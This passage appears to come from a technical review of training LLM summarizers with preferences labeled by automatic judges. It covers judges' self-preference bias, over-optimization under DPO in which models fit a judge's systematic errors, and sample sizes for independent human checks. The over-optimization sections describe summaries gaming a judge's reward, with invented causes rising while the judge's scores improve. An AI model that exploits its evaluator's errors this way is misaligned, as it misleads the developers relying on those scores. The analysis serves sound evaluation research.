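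Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favor their own writing because they recognize it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to identify their own summaries. This raised accuracy above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries grew roughly in proportion. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, showed the same relationship between recognition and preference. In a simpler and more direct test, the prompt named the source of each summary but swapped the names. On XSum, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labeled with their own name. Swapping the names made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or with Llama 2.

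LLM judges don't always favor their own summaries. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) compares the score a model gives its own summaries with the average score other models give them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries higher than the other judges did, and Llama-3.1-70B rated its own lower, so a developer can't correct for self-preference by subtracting the same amount from every judge's scores.

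A judge's bias toward its own summaries can affect the training labels only when the two summaries in a pair come from different models. In the work of Ye and colleagues, one model wrote both. In FeedSum, the 13 summarizers included Llama3-70B, which was also the judge for three of the four sets of labels. If it favored its own summaries, they would have been chosen too often. Song and colleagues report the chosen summaries only by broad groups of models, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

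The same issue can distort the final evaluation. When Ye and colleagues had ChatGPT compare their summaries of Reddit posts with those of models trained on human preferences, theirs won only 39% to 43% of the comparisons. They think ChatGPT favored the other models partly because it was trained for the same purpose as them. That would be the bias toward similar models that Goel and colleagues measured, although the missing details in Ye and colleagues' summaries could also explain the result.

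### Can a model judge itself?

One of FeedSum's four sets of labels came from Llama3-8B, the model being trained, and DPO on those labels made its summaries less faithful. Errors shared by the judge and the summarizer could explain the drop, but so could poor labels in general, because Llama3-8B was much the weaker of the study's two judges.

Three details of the experiment favor that simpler explanation:

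- Gemma-2B, a model from a different developer, also became less faithful after training on the same ratings. It would not share Llama's particular weaknesses, although models from different developers do have some in common.
- Llama3-8B did not write any of the summaries in the pairs. Its labels could therefore miss typical errors of its own only where other models had made them as well.
- Labels from Llama3-70B, a close relative of the trained model, gave the best result in the study. With the detailed checks, they raised Llama3-8B from 0.864 to 0.931 in the automatic check, and they helped Gemma-2B less (0.558 to 0.613). Similar mistakes should have produced the opposite pattern. Gemma also had trouble writing any summary of a long document, so this comparison is a weak one.

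A cleaner experiment would use two models of similar accuracy from different families, A and B, and train each separately on labels from A and on labels from B. If shared errors matter, each model should do worse with its own labels than with the other's. A judge that is weak but doesn't share either model's errors would hurt both equally.

Lakara and colleagues studied whether a model's internal signals reveal its own errors. They measured their detector against GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 summaries by each model. Its F1 score fell from 0.81 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 0.68 at 1.5 billion and 0.56 at 3 billion. They conclude that the errors of more faithful models are harder to detect, even from the model's own internal signals.

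That conclusion is too strong, because F1 tends to fall when errors become rarer. GPT-4o labeled 76 summaries unfaithful for the smallest model and only 31 for the largest. Balanced accuracy, which corrects for this, is about 77%, 61% and 67% from the smallest model to the largest, calculated from the published figures. So there is no steady decline, and the signals did better than the 50% expected from guessing at every size. These estimates can't be more precise because the first test had only 24 faithful summaries and the last had only 31 unfaithful ones.

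### Training too far

If the labels contain a systematic mistake, it also matters how closely the summarizer fits them. In reinforcement learning, *over-optimization* is when the measured reward keeps rising while the real quality of the outputs levels off and then drops. The same pattern appears with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested how summary quality changes as models move further from their reference model during preference training. The researchers trained Pythia models of three sizes, up to 6.9 billion parameters, on Reddit summaries with DPO and two similar methods, and varied how far the models could move. GPT-4 then compared the results with summaries from the dataset. Quality rose at first and then fell, often before the model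 had gone through the data once. People labeled the preferences and GPT-4 judged overall quality, so the experiment can't show what happens to faithfulness under automatic labels.

The invented example suggests that the pattern would be similar. A lower $\beta$ lets the model move further, and the same formula gives the error rates for each value:

| $\beta$ | Wrong names | Invented causes | Both |
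|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 12% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 5% | 23% | 11% |
| 1 | 1% | 27% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 36% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 94% | 28% |

Down to $\beta = 1$, the judge's correct labels on names remove more errors than its wrong labels on causes add. Below that, there are almost no wrong names left to remove, and the number of invented causes keeps growing. The judge would prefer each row to the one above it, including the last, where the overall error rate is higher than before training, so a developer can't use the judge to decide when to stop.

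Some studies of summaries hint at over-optimization. Repeated rounds of MPO made summaries copy more. In Ye and colleagues' work, DeepSeek's AlignScore rose by 0.7 points while ChatGPT came to prefer DeepSeek's earlier summaries. Lakara and colleagues found almost no effect when they varied $\beta$ between 0.2 and 0.8. That would make sense if their labels had no systematic mistake, since they themselves had inserted the errors in the rejected summaries. They also went through the data ten times and kept the version of the model that scored best on GPT-4o's faithfulness measure. This protects against training for too long, to the extent that GPT-4o detects the errors, but they used the same measure to choose the model and to report the final result.

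In FeedSum, faithfulness stayed close to 0.93 as the number of preference pairs rose from 23,000 to 92,000. The same judge labeled the pairs and scored faithfulness, so the scores would not reveal a growing error that the judge prefers. None of these experiments used human checks to track faithfulness as the model moved further from its reference copy.

### Who labeled and who evaluated

A fault in the labels can only show up if something other than the labeler evaluates the trained model. The main studies vary a lot in how separate the evaluator is from the labeler.

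| Study | Source of the labels | Who or what evaluated the results | Did the labeler also evaluate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Fixed rule, beam search wins | AlignScore, ten students | No |
| Ye and colleagues | SBERTScore and SummaC-Conv | AlignScore, FactCC, GPT-4o-mini | No |
| Song and colleagues, detailed checks | Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B, GPT-4o, three annotators per task | Yes |
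| Lakara and colleagues | Errors added to good summaries by an LLM | GPT-4o | No |
| Ri and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Four political science students | No |
| Mishra and colleagues | Edits by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-4, two medical students | Yes |
| Seethakantha and colleagues, main experiment | Rewrites guided by MedCAT or an LLM | Clinicians | No |
| Liu, Ni and colleagues | Medical verifier | The same verifier, GPT-4o, two researchers | Yes |
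| Ling and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | Yes |

When the labeler also evaluated the trained summarizer, its scores tended to show a larger gain than an outside model's did. In both FeedSum and VERI-DPO, GPT-4o measured a little more than half of the labeler's gain. The rest may reflect the labeler's own preferences, but GPT-4o also makes mistakes. In FeedSum, people found a larger gain (0.078) than either model did, though they judged only 70 summaries per system.

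A "No" in the last column does not guarantee independence, since the labeling and test metrics of Ye and colleagues are related.

### How to design an independent check

The easiest protection is to test the judge before training. For each kind of error, a developer can take about 100 faithful summaries, put one such error into a copy of each, and see how often the judge prefers the original. With 100 pairs, a judge with no preference will pick the original 40% to 60% of the time in about 95% of such tests. If the judge picks the original 40% of the time or less for one kind of error, that is a strong warning against using its labels for that kind. The errors should resemble those the summarizer makes, since a judge can be good at detecting artificial errors and bad at detecting real ones, as FactCC was.

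After training, a second model or metric that was not used to label the pairs or choose between versions of the summarizer should evaluate the summaries. Preferably, it should be a model from a different family whose mistakes overlap little with the labeler's. If the labeler's scores improve much more than the second evaluator's, a developer can quickly find what the labeler has been rewarding by reading the summaries that the two score differently.

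An evaluator that ranks existing systems well may still fail when used for training. The small judge in FeedSum had a rank correlation of 0.800 with human rankings when it compared whole summarizers, though it was poor at scoring single summaries. But those summarizers had not been trained on its ratings. Once a model has been trained on a judge's ratings, the judge's mistakes no longer average out, because training has favored the summaries that benefit from them.

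Only people who check the statements against the source can settle the matter, and they should record the type of each error. In the hypothetical example, people who counted only total errors would see a fall from 20% to 11% and miss the growth in invented causes. FeedSum's automatic checks assign a type to every flagged sentence, and one type is a faulty link between statements, such as a false cause. Its human annotators marked each sentence only yes or no, so nobody can tell whether they found a different mix of errors than the judge did. Seethakantha and colleagues' clinicians separated unsupported details from contradictions, which showed that DPO had reduced only the unsupported details.

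Ye and colleagues had ChatGPT sort errors by type. One category, extrinsic errors, would include invented causes, but they do not report in their summary of the results how that category changed. The categories also overlap, because an invented cause is both an extrinsic error and an error about a relationship. For a human check, it is better to use categories that do not overlap and to ask annotators to point to the supporting sentence in the source, so that they do not accept a statement merely because it sounds right.

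### How many summaries people need to check

Many of the human checks described in this report are too small to confirm the gains they are supposed to confirm. Suppose the share of faithful sentences rises from 90% to 95%. If people check $n$ sentences from each system, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{n} + \frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{n}}.$$

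With 300 sentences per system, the standard error of the difference is 0.021, so the rise of 0.05 is 2.3 standard errors. With 100 sentences, the standard error is 0.037 and the rise is only 1.35 standard errors. Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they rule out chance, so the smaller check would be inconclusive even though the improvement is real.

This calculation overstates the evidence, because sentences from the same summary are not independent. If a model misunderstands an article, several of its sentences may be wrong at once. When each summary has $k$ sentences whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size is the number of sentences divided by $1 + (k-1)\rho$. With three sentences per summary and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1.4, so the 300 sentences count as about 214, and 2.3 standard errors become 2.0.

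A study needs about 430 independent sentences per system to detect this improvement four times out of five, or about 600 with the correction, which is 200 summaries of three sentences each. Testing both systems on the same articles helps somewhat, because it removes differences in difficulty. Such a check is affordable. Song and colleagues paid a little over $750 for 420 summaries, with three annotators on each task, so 400 summaries (200 per system) would cost around $700 at that rate. But crowdworkers miss many errors, and experts cost more.

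By the same calculation, if FeedSum's summaries averaged three sentences, the gain measured in the human check with its best labels is about 3.4 standard errors, or 2.9 with the correction. The decline with the small judge's labels is 1.1 standard errors.

Checking each type of error separately takes even more data, because each type is rare. If invented causes rose from 1% to 2% of all sentences, people would have to check nearly 1,200 sentences per system before the difference reached two standard errors. It is more efficient to choose articles where the error is likely, such as reports of an accident whose cause is still unknown. In the hypothetical example, with 100 such articles, the rise from 20% to 36% would be 2.6 standard errors. A random 100 articles would include only about 30 of them, and the same rise would be 1.4 standard errors.
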